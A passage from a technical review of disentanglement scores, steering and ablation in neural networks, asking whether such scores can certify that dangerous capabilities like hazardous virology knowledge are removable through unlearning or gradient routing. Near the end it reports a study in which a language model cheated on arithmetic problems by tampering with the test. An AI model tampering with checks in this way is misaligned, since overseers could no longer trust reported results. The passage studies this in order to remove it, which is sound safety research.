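The group scores work well when a researcher knows which units belong together. When a network has thousands of units and the grouping is unknown, there are far too many possible groupings to try. Zhang and Sugiyama list the choice of grouping as an open problem.

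### Mixed codes can look purer as units multiply

Even a thoroughly mixed code can get a good score when there are many more units than factors. Joshi and colleagues constructed codes in which every unit is a different weighted sum of all five factors. As they increased the number of units, DCI disentanglement, computed on 1,000 samples, rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many units as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many (50 units).

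A likely reason is that some of the many mixtures happen to resemble a single factor, and the probe relies mostly on those. If the mixtures point in random directions, the unit closest to a given factor typically has a correlation of about 0.75 with it when there are seven or eight units, and about 0.90 when there are 50. DCI weights units by their importance to the probe, so units the probe barely uses hardly affect the score.

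The score is a very misleading guide to which units to delete in order to remove a factor. Any five of the 50 units are generally enough to calculate all five factors, so an engineer could delete the other 45, including every unit that appears to encode a single factor, without removing any factor.

InfoM should not rise in this way. It scores each unit separately and weights all active units equally, so adding more random mixtures leaves its expected value unchanged. MIG should also remain low, because the second-best unit improves along with the best. With 50 random mixtures of five factors, their gap averages about 0.36 bits, which is a MIG of roughly 0.08 if each factor is divided into 20 equally common intervals.

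Other codes produce the opposite error. Joshi and colleagues encoded each factor in several units that are informative only together, such as the sine and cosine of an angle. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each factor with one unit, fell from about 0.85 with two units per factor to about 0.65 with ten, even though the factors remained fully recoverable. The scores based on mutual information also declined, while DCI disentanglement stayed near 1. The decline is appropriate for a compactness score such as MIG, but an exact InfoM would stay at 1 because each unit still depends on only one factor.

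Joshi and colleagues recommend using several scores and comparing the code with one that has as many units as factors. Scoring a deliberately mixed code with the same number of units as the trained code would also help. If random mixtures of five factors score 0.80 with 50 units, then a score of 0.80 for a trained code with 50 units is no evidence of modularity.

### Good scores by chance

Joshi and colleagues also scored codes made of random numbers, which should get about 0. The MCC reached 0.83 when there were half as many units as samples. The score is based on the unit that correlates most strongly with each factor, and with enough units and few samples, some unit will correlate well by chance.

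They derive an approximate minimum for the chance score with $m$ units and $n$ samples:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

Their comparison figures for this formula correspond to ten units and 20 samples, for which it gives 0.48. The 0.83 is surprisingly far above that. Four samples would give a value close to 0.83, so the team may have calculated it on the fifth of the data that they set aside as a test set for some other scores.

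They conclude that the ratio of units to samples determines the chance score, and they warn against using MCC when this ratio exceeds 0.1. But this conclusion contradicts their formula, where the number of samples matters much more because the number of units enters only through its logarithm. With 4,096 units and 8,192 samples, the ratio is again one half, yet the formula gives a chance score of only 0.05. We therefore can't apply the 0.83 to a large network just because the ratio is the same.

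Random codes got non-trivial scores from MIG and the InfoMEC family as well. For InfoM, more data doesn't solve the problem. It divides a unit's largest entry by the sum of its entries, and for a random unit all of these entries are estimation errors. With more samples they all shrink in proportion, so the ratio remains the same. For independent yes-or-no factors with both values equally common, and bins that hold equal numbers of samples, the expected InfoM of a purely random code is roughly:

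| Factors | 2 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

These values are the same for 300 samples and for 300,000. With two factors and two bins, an InfoM of 0.6 is therefore no better than noise.

### A language-model layer with 300 labelled examples

Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers often have far fewer labelled examples than units when they study language models, such as a few hundred examples for a Llama model with 4,096 units in a layer. Suppose there are 300 examples and ten independent yes-or-no concepts, each present in half of the examples.

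Random units would already give the following results:

- **MCC:** The formula gives about 0.24. This is far below 0.83, but a unit that really does track a concept weakly could easily have a lower correlation than the luckiest random unit.
- **MIG:** With 20 bins, the best random unit for a concept seems to carry about 0.12 bits. The runner-up seems to carry nearly as much, so MIG is below 0.01. A layer with many exact copies of every concept also gets a MIG near 0, so the score can't distinguish the two.
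- **InfoM:** The score is about 0.06. If 40 of the 4,096 units each encoded one concept perfectly and the rest were random, it would only rise to about 0.07, because it averages over all active units.
- **Explicitness:** With 4,096 inputs, a linear probe can almost always fit 300 examples perfectly, so an InfoE calculated on the same examples would be 1 even for random numbers.

UniBound has a similar problem. Tokui and Sato could calculate the information in many units jointly because a variational autoencoder provides the necessary probabilities. With 300 examples from an ordinary network, the other 4,095 units almost certainly have a different pattern of activity for every example. If the probabilities are estimated by counting, these units appear to determine every concept, so UniBound is 0 for any code.

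Three controls account for chance. The simplest, which Joshi and colleagues recommend for any published score, is to calculate every score on random codes with the same numbers of units, factors and examples. Only the amount by which a score exceeds this baseline counts as evidence.

But random numbers are a crude substitute for real activity, because many units in a real network are correlated and some are active on only a few examples. If each of the 4,096 units were active on just three of the 300 examples, about 500 of them would, by chance, be active only on examples with a given concept. A baseline of uniform random numbers would not reproduce this.

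Shuffled labels are a better baseline in this case. The investigator keeps the real activities, randomly reassigns the labels among the examples, and recalculates the score, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. All ten labels of an example should move together, which preserves any correlations between the concepts and removes only their connection to the network. Examples that are variations of one sentence should also move together, since otherwise the shuffled data would contain more independent examples than the real data.

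The third control is **held-out selection**. If the best of 4,096 units is scored on the same examples used to choose it, the score will be too high. Instead, one can choose the unit on 150 examples and score it on another 150. By the same formula, the best random unit has a correlation of about 0.33 on the first 150 examples. On the other 150, its correlation is 0 on average and usually within 0.08 of that. Bins, thresholds and probe settings should also be chosen using only the first 150.

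The shuffled baseline is still necessary with held-out selection, because the InfoM of a random unit isn't 0 even on new examples. One should check that the chosen unit carries more information about its concept than it does with shuffled labels before asking how much of its information concerns other concepts.

These controls can show that a unit's connection to a concept is real, but they don't reveal copies. To look for copies, an investigator can train a probe for the concept on the other 4,095 units, using the first half of the examples, and test it on the second half. This is a practical version of UniBound's comparison, restricted to information that the probe can use. If the probe predicts the concept as well as the chosen unit does, the rest of the layer also holds that information, either in copies or through correlated concepts. If the probe does worse, copies may still exist,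 because 150 examples may be too few to train a probe for a concept that is spread thinly over hundreds of units.

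## What happens when high-scoring units are changed

A unit can encode a factor perfectly, with no copies elsewhere, and still have no influence on the network's output. Suppose size and colour are independent, unit 1 holds the size and unit 2 holds the colour. The next layer has one output that names the colour and another that estimates the object's price. MIG, InfoM, CInfoM and an ideal DCI are all 1, whatever the weights from unit 2 to these outputs:

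| Weight to the colour output | Weight to the price output | Effect of deleting unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0 | the network can't name colours |
| 1 | 1 | the network can't name colours and misjudges prices |

The scores use only the factor labels and the units' activities, so they are the same for all three networks. They measure the information someone can read from a unit, which may differ from what the network uses. Finding out what the network uses requires changing the unit and observing the output. *Ablation* deletes a unit by fixing its activity, usually at zero or its average. *Steering* raises or lowers the activity to push the output in some direction.

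### Steering four known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared disentanglement scores with the effects of steering. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They ran these sentences through the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several types of sparse autoencoder and linear probe on the models' activity.

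In some versions of the autoencoders' training data, positive sentiment was more common in science sentences, with correlations from 0.1 to 1. The language models' weights stayed fixed, so the correlation could affect which features an autoencoder learned but not how the language model worked.

The autoencoders scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness (three of the DCI-ES scores) but low on completeness. Most features were informative about one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. When a probe could use only a limited number of features, its performance generally levelled off at about ten, but with one type of autoencoder it had not levelled off even at 50.

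The high disentanglement may partly reflect the number of features. Joshi and colleagues found that DCI disentanglement can rise with the number of units even in a thoroughly mixed code. In one autoencoder for Pythia, 128 features could be active at once and 97.6% were zero, which implies roughly 5,000 features for four concepts.

Given these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a feature would affect its own concept and little else. They tested this as follows:

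1. For each concept value, such as "science", choose the feature whose activity correlates with it most strongly.
2. Set that feature to five times its highest activity on the training data.
3. Use probes on the model's final layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept value change.

If $\Delta_i$ is the change for the intended value, the feature's *selectivity* is

$$S_i=\frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_j|\Delta_j|}$$

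where *j* runs over all values of the other three concepts. The table gives the mean selectivity, with the highest value for any feature in brackets. The shift autoencoder learns from the differences between pairs of sentences.

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
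| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Selectivity divides the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the side effects, so these values are not shares of the total effect. A selectivity of 1 means that the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect, and a feature with no side effects would have an infinite selectivity. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, which is therefore 20% of the total. At 0.84, the intended effect is 46% of the total.

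The side effects are a sum over seven to nine values, depending on the concept, so a feature that moved every value equally would have a selectivity of between 0.11 and 0.14. At a selectivity of 0.25, the average unintended value moves about half as much as the intended one, and at 0.84 about a seventh as much. The sum also tends to count one side effect more than once, since a shift from present to past tense changes the log-odds of both tenses. The best autoencoder was therefore fairly selective relative to any single side effect, although the side effects together were still larger than the intended effect.

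Raising the correlation in the autoencoders' training data from 0.1 to 0.9 increased mean selectivity in four of the six comparisons and reduced it in two.

### Why additive effects can still be unselective

The side effects might arise because features interact, so that the effect of one depends on the activity of another. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features separately and then together. The sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00.

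Additive effects can still be unselective. Suppose one feature raises the log-odds of "science" by 2 and of "positive" by 1, and another raises them by 0.5 and 2. Steering both raises "science" by 2.5 and "positive" by 3, the sums of the separate effects, but each feature still affects both concepts. Effects in a linear system add up whatever the weights, but they are selective only if each feature has zero weight on every concept other than its own.

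For the shift autoencoder, the additivity should follow from the design of the test. Mueller and colleagues trained that autoencoder on the final layer, where the linear probes are also applied, so there is no later computation in which two features could interact. The result is more informative for the other autoencoders, which they trained on a middle layer.

### Amplifying a feature is not deleting it

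Setting a feature to five times its maximum can push the network into a state it never reaches on ordinary text, while deleting the feature changes nothing on sentences where it was already inactive. The side effects of steering a feature this way may therefore exaggerate the damage from deleting it. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) reports a large difference between amplifying and deleting "super-neurons", which have strong connections to more than 500 features. Deleting them had less effect than deleting neurons with fewer connections, but amplifying them often had a far greater effect.

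*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports an experiment that deleted sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 while the model predicted which of two names in a sentence was the indirect object. Each feature responded mainly to one name in that role. Deleting a feature reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by an average of 0.67 logits when that answer was the name the feature responded to, and had almost no effect otherwise. But the preference averaged 3.71 logits before any deletion, and the model still got 98% of the prompts right with fifteen features deleted at once.

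Deletion thus had specific but weak effects, whereas steering in Mueller and colleagues' experiment had strong effects that were not specific. The tasks and models differ, so the results are not directly comparable. The weak effect of deletion does fit the low completeness that Mueller and colleagues measured, because deleting one of ten features that encode a concept would probably leave most of it in place.

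### Features that detect and features that act

Another objection concerns the choice of feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish *input features*, which respond to certain words in the text, from *output features*, which make the model produce certain words. They start from the 20 words that a feature's direction would promote most if one applied the model's output layer to it directly, and then calculate two scores:

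- The **input score** is the share of the words that activate the feature most strongly that are among those 20.
- The **output score** is based on how much more likely the model is to produce one of the 20 after a neutral prompt when someone amplifies the feature.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When it was strongly amplified, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than writing about primary things. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate amplification produced fluent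 sentences about hair.

Selecting features by output score improved steering. The average number of intended words per generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, the best selection raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement on this benchmark, but they compare against lower scores published by its creators. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering.

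This is a serious objection to the steering test, because Mueller and colleagues chose features by their correlation with the input. They anticipated it and repeated the experiment with features chosen by their estimated effect on the final-layer probe for the intended concept. The effects were much larger but slightly less selective, so choosing features that act on the output did not remove the side effects. However, this method selects only for a large intended effect, and a search that also penalized side effects might find more selective features.

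The experiment has other limits. Its generated sentences are far less varied than ordinary text, and it covered only four concepts, none of them continuous. It also used probes to measure the effects of changing units. A probe on the final layer is closer to the model's output than one on a middle layer, but it can still detect information that doesn't affect which word comes next.

### Scores that change the factors

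The *interventional robustness score* (IRS) includes interventions in its definition, but they change the factors and not the units. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, designed it to measure whether a unit stays the same when its own factor is fixed and the others change. For one unit and one factor, the calculation is:

1. Fix the factor at one value and average the unit's activity over the other factors.
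2. Set the other factors to every possible combination and find the largest departure from that average.
3. Do this for every value of the factor and average the results, weighted by how common each value is.
4. Divide by the largest departure from the unit's overall average when all factors can vary, and subtract the result from 1.

The unit's score is its highest result for any factor. Because step 2 uses the worst case, rare combinations count as much as common ones. Suppose half of all objects are large and 1% are blue, independently of size. A unit that is active for large objects unless they are blue scores above 0.99 on modularity but only 0.02 on IRS.

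Suter and colleagues found similar cases in trained networks. Among 50 units from five variational autoencoders, the modularity score and IRS mostly agreed. But one unit that tracked an object's scale ranked in the top third by modularity and in the bottom 4% by IRS, because changes in the object's position or orientation also changed the unit's value considerably.

Researchers usually estimate IRS from existing labelled data. The method can correct for correlations with a common cause, such as a 3D printer that makes certain shapes only in certain colours. But like the other scores, it can't test combinations of factor values that are missing from the data. IRS also ignores the unit's outgoing weights, so a unit with no influence on the output can get a perfect score of 1.

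In *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025) object that IRS penalizes correct codes when factors cause one another. In one of their datasets, the angle of a pendulum and the position of a light determine the length and position of the pendulum's shadow. They argue that changing the angle must change the representation of the shadow, so they don't use IRS on this dataset. They do use it on a dataset of rendered objects, where a common background constrains the factors but no factor causes another.

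The objection doesn't quite fit the definition of IRS. To test a unit for shadow length, IRS fixes the shadow length and changes the angle, so a unit that encodes only shadow length stays the same and gets a perfect score. The difficulty is that many of the required pictures are physically impossible, since the shadow would not match the pendulum. Suter and colleagues avoid this by assuming that factors don't cause one another.

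The objection applies more directly to steering, because steering doesn't hold the other concepts fixed. If a network calculates the shadow from the angle, changing its unit for the angle should also change its prediction of the shadow. Similarly, scientific prose often uses the passive voice, so steering a language model towards science may appropriately increase its use of passives. Low selectivity may therefore reflect a correct model of how the concepts are related. The side effect is still a problem for someone who wants to delete the unit, even if it reflects a real relationship between the concepts.

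### Grouping units by their effects

One can also group units by what they do, without starting from labelled factors. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared two criteria for grouping them. Two units are similar by the *upstream* criterion if they respond to the same inputs or the same changes in input, and by the *downstream* criterion if changing them affects the network's output or error in similar ways.

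In one study, researchers trained more than 300 networks to recognize handwritten digits and grouped the units in each hidden layer by several versions of both the upstream and downstream criteria. The upstream versions mostly agreed with one another about which units belong together, and so did the downstream versions. The upstream groupings agreed little with the downstream ones, and training increased that agreement only slightly. This held for wider and deeper networks too.

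Disentanglement scores are upstream measures, so this result is evidence that they can group a network's units differently than the units' effects on the output would. The evidence is limited because digit recognition may not have separate parts that a network could divide among its units. Lange and colleagues suggest that the two groupings might agree better in larger networks trained on more structured tasks.

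Training with dropout, which randomly switches off units, made the groups in these experiments more distinct, mainly because units within a group became near-copies of one another. A network trained this way can look more modular and also be harder to change by deleting single units.

In language models, researchers can now estimate the downstream effects of large numbers of units at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to trace which neurons contribute to an output, and finds that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as sparse-autoencoder features. Such a method would give the colour unit in the opening example an effect of zero if its outgoing weights were zero.

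### Do selective units matter more?

If selectivity were a good guide to what a network uses, deleting selective units should do more damage than deleting others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on image classifiers. They measured a unit's selectivity by comparing its average activity for its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average for all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

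$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers then deleted units one at a time and measured the increase in the network's test error. The rank correlation between selectivity and this increase was only 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits. In a network for the CIFAR-10 photographs it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to increase the error less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. Replacing selectivity with the mutual information between the unit and the class gave similar results.

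These experiments measured the effect on all classes together, which can hide damage to a single class. With 1,000 equally common classes, losing one entirely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy separately for each class and found that some units are important for specific classes. The importance of units was also more class-specific than that of random directions in the same layer, although the two differed little in their importance for overall accuracy. According to the review in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), deleting a selective unit can raise accuracy on other classes enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

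*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that copies in other units could explain why ablation studies conflict. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective units to learn its task. To test that, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports their finding that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that it sometimes makes them worse.

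In newer results from language models, selective units matter more, at least when researchers delete them in groups. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies neurons that distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "match" or "light". In models with up to 345 million parameters, deleting about 50 of these neurons changed the output three to five times as much as deleting a matched group. In GPT-2, deleting neurons for one meaning made sentences with that meaning harder to predict but hardly affected sentences with the other meaning. All the effects were small, and in models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, deleting the selective neurons had only 1.2 to 2.1 times the effect of deleting matched groups.

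The difference between deleting selected units and deleting random ones can also shrink as more units are deleted. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), deleting the 0.5% of units most closely linked to a grammatical task had an average effect of 5.34% on performance, against 0.97% for random units. With 5% of the units, the effects were 15.17% and 12.72%, so deleting that many damages the model almost regardless of which units are chosen.

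A large effect doesn't show that units are selective, either. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that deleting 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons in Pythia-160M hurt its predictions much more than deleting the same number of other neurons from the same layers. But these neurons were chosen because they had counterparts in another model, GPT-2, not for being selective.

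The most recent evidence on single neurons is discouraging. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) measures how deleting neurons affects a model's ability to predict the text of step-by-step reasoning. The model has 250,880 neurons of the relevant kind, and deleting one typically had an effect too small for the experiment to measure. Importance rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.06 for single neurons, compared with 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100.

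An alternative is to remove a *direction*, a weighted combination of units, from the whole layer. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Deleting the unit's output had almost no effect on the model's predictions, but removing the direction for this distinction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. The network used the distinction that the unit's activity indicated, but didn't depend on that unit for it.

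## Whether a score can certify that a capability is removable

Suppose a unit gets a CInfoM of nearly 1 for a dangerous skill. An engineer concludes that deleting the unit will remove the skill permanently and harm nothing else. That conclusion also requires six premises:

1. One of the labelled factors really represents the capability.
2. Every ability that must survive is also on the list of factors.
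3. The test data contain the combinations of factors that matter.
4. The network uses the information in the unit.
5. No other units hold that information or can rebuild it.
6. The loss survives further training.

People choose the list of factors before they compute anything, so a score can't confirm that they chose well.

### A capability is not a label on an input

A factor has a value for every input. A text is about virology or it isn't. A capability belongs to the network. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines it as measurable behaviour whose average quality over a whole distribution of questions and prompts,

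$$\mathbb E_{q\sim Q,\;p\sim P}\left[m(M;q,p)\right],$$

stays well above a baseline and doesn't depend on small changes in wording. Here $M$ is the network, $q$ a question, $p$ the prompt around it and $m$ the quality of the response. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise treats a capability as a regularity across groups of similar test items, because a network can fail a single item merely because its wording is ambiguous.

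The variable "can answer virology questions" has the same value on every input to a fixed network. Its entropy is therefore zero, as is its mutual information with any unit, so normalizing by the entropy gives 0/0. A score has to use a substitute that varies between inputs, such as the topic of a text, whether a task requires virology, or whether the network answers correctly.

Topic is the easiest thing to label, but a prompt's topic may not match the capability it requires. "Translate this sentence about influenza into French" is about virology but requires no knowledge of it. A question about a child with a fever, a cough and a rash that began at the hairline doesn't mention a virus, but answering it requires knowing about measles. A unit that detects virology vocabulary can therefore get a perfect score on topic labels, even though deleting it might leave the answer about the rash unchanged.

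A label for whether a task *requires* virology is closer to the capability, but people have to judge which tasks qualify, and they make mistakes. In the earlier example, getting 5% of the labels wrong lowered a pure unit's CInfoM from 1 to 0.44.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reduces the effect of lucky guesses by putting the four options of each question in all 24 possible orders. The small language model it tested answered 560 of 1,273 questions on hazardous biology correctly, but only 172 of them in every order.

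Whichever label is chosen, an investigator still has to measure the capability itself by deleting the unit and testing the network on tasks whose topic doesn't match the knowledge they require.

### The ability nobody listed

Suppose a quarter of a set of texts are about virology, a quarter are about other biology, and half are about neither. Investigators label each text for virology and for formal style, which is independent of topic. One unit is active on every biology text, including those about virology. It carries 0.31 bits of information about virology and none about style, so its CInfoM is 1, the maximum. If the investigators add a label for other biology, the score drops to 0.25, although the unit and the texts haven't changed.

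Minimality, the score by Almudévar and Ortega, gives some warning here. Virology accounts for only 0.31 of the unit's 1 bit, so the unit must hold something else. But if the test set contains no other biology texts, minimality is also 1.

Research on *unlearning*, which retrains a finished network to remove chosen knowledge, shows how easily people overlook such damage. These methods change weights instead of deleting units, but they may also remove other knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), unlearning lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's average on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and its accuracy in college biology held up. But its accuracy in introductory virology dropped sharply. The average hardly reflects a drop like this, since a 25-point fall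 in one subject would lower it by less than half a point.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for this kind of damage systematically. They had a language model write harmless questions using keywords from hazardous biology texts. After unlearning, 45.7% of the answers to 105 such questions got the lowest possible grade, compared with none before, while the MMLU average fell by about one point. The model couldn't give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry.

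Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to find harmless questions that the unlearned model would fail. The unlearned model failed 98.7% of the final 75 questions, but this figure measures how well the search worked, not how common such failures are. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that also accept images, where a gap may appear only for certain pairings of image and question.

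No finite list of factors can rule out such gaps. A search can find some of them, and each one it finds is another ability to add to the list.

Sometimes the capabilities themselves overlap. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) points out that biological knowledge includes much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon. It may then be impossible to remove the dangerous capability without harming the useful one, whichever units hold them.

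### Missing combinations, unused units and copies

If all the virology texts in a test set are in academic English, a unit that encodes "virology" and a unit that encodes "virology in academic English" get the same score. The missing large blue objects caused the same problem, but it is easier to fix with language than with photographs because an investigator can write virology questions in Spanish or in slang.

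The scores do not depend on a unit's outgoing weights, so ablation is needed to test whether the network uses the unit. Farrell and colleagues studied one sparse-autoencoder feature that responded fairly specifically to text about evolution, mutation and natural selection. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the feature was active mainly on the correct answer. When they set the feature to zero, the model still gave that answer a probability above 0.99. The model switched to a wrong answer only when they forced the feature to about −20, far outside its normal range.

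UniBound is relevant to whether other units hold copies of the same information, but with thousands of units it is more practical to train a new decoder on the units that remain after removal. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder to represent the handwritten digits 0–4 in one half of its code and 5–9 in the other, then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. This decoder reconstructed 5–9 well but produced nearly the same image for every example of 0–4, which is good evidence that the second half held little information about those digits.

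Even if the remaining units hold no copy of what an engineer deleted, they might be able to rebuild it. Cloud and colleagues found that an ordinary autoencoder trained on only one of the two sets of digits produced codes that let a decoder accurately reconstruct the other set. General features such as pen strokes were apparently enough.

### What further training brings back

A score describes a frozen network, so it can't show how quickly the network would relearn a removed capability. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, ranked the neurons of DistilBERT, a small language model, by how differently they respond to place names and to other words, then deleted the top half. The model's F1 score for recognizing names (1 is perfect) fell from 0.937 to 0.034, but two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. Neurons in earlier layers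 had taken over the role of the deleted ones, and some of them had responded to similar concepts before the deletion.

This was a severe test, because the retraining used the full data for the original task. Fast recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there, since a model can learn some tasks quickly from scratch. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes *latent* capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from *absent* ones, which require training. To tell how close a deleted capability is to absent, one has to compare the model with one that never learned it.

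Further training can restore a removed capability even if it doesn't involve the forbidden subject. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned another unlearned model only on harmless questions that it had failed. Its average grade on the questions built from keywords rose from 3.5 to above 7 out of 10, but its share of harmful answers to dangerous prompts also rose, from zero to 10% with one training method and to 90% with another. An ordinary update could therefore undo a removal accidentally.

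### Networks built with a removable part

The method that Cloud and colleagues used to divide the digits, *gradient routing*, creates a removable part during training, so nobody has to search for one afterwards. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, use a version that works as follows:

1. Designate a small part of the network for the target topic.
2. On texts labelled with that topic, run the whole network but update only the designated part.
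3. On some of the other texts, switch the designated part off, so that the rest learns to work without it.
4. On the remaining texts, train normally.
5. After training, set the designated weights to zero.

Cloud and colleagues applied an earlier version to virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. After deleting those units, they repaired the model with brief training on general text and then retrained it on two passages of hazardous biology. The table gives the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text:

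| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| General web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

Deletion alone hurt performance on general text slightly more than on biology, so these units were not removable in the sense used here. The effect was selective only after the repair, when the loss remained 0.18 higher on biology and 0.03 higher on general text.

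Shilov and colleagues got a cleaner result when they removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. The designated part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. After deletion, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles, while the cost to general knowledge was equivalent to about 5% of the training compute. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on a mixture of biology and other text until they were as good at biology as an ordinary model:

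| Model | Biology text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Unlearned after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 85 million |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science articles | 92 million |
| Designated part deleted | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology, and relearning took roughly two thirds as much text. That is strong evidence for a lasting loss, at least in a small model. Performance on neighbouring subjects fell somewhat, but it also fell when the researchers simply left out the biology articles.

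*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with several removable modules. It reports a *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match the network's performance. On children's stories sorted by topic, the ratio was 0.95 for topics whose modules were kept. After the module for stories about deadlines was deleted, the ratio on those stories was still 0.61. A model that had never trained on such stories reached 0.65, because predicting them depends mostly on general storytelling. Deleting a module can therefore remove at most what the topic's own data added.

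In a larger model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, deleting a module worked about as well as leaving its data out of training. The lost capability was also much harder to recover by fine-tuning than it was after unlearning. But Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on only about 0.5 million tokens per domain, an eightieth of the text each domain had in training, while Cloud and colleagues used two passages, so "robust to relearning" refers to tests of very different severity.

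Routing has an advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete. With half of the data labelled, the deleted domains had a compute ratio of 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with filtering. This is probably because the designated part already does the relevant computation on unlabelled texts, so it also absorbs much of what the network learns from them. But this absorption can extend beyond the intended topic. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one unit, the words most closely aligned with that unit also included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas".

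The largest experiments so far remove a behaviour instead of a subject. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems that it could also pass by tampering with the test. Deleting the designated part of the model reduced cheating to nearly zero and kept the improvement on honest solutions. When they added and deleted the same part without routing, the model still cheated on about 22% of problems.

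Cloud, Shilov, Roland and their colleagues report no disentanglement score in their main texts, so their experiments don't show whether a score would have predicted the outcome. The experiments would make a good test of the scores, though. Roland and colleagues can control how removable a domain is by setting how often its texts also update the shared weights. Someone could train networks at different settings, compute CInfoM for each, and check whether it tracks the effect of deletion.

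### A low score is not proof either

A capability can be removable even if its units score badly. As earlier examples showed, correlated factors lower the InfoM of a perfect code, and wrong labels lower its CInfoM.

The capability may also occupy a direction instead of a unit. The rotated code (*s* + *c*, *s* − *c*) has a modularity of 0, but an engineer can still remove size and keep colour intact by subtracting half the sum of the two units from each, which leaves *c* and −*c*. Mueller and colleagues found that supervised linear probes, which look for such directions, identified known concepts better than sparse-autoencoder features did, until the correlation between concepts exceeded 0.9. A direction that reveals a concept still has to pass the same tests as a unit before anyone can call it removable.

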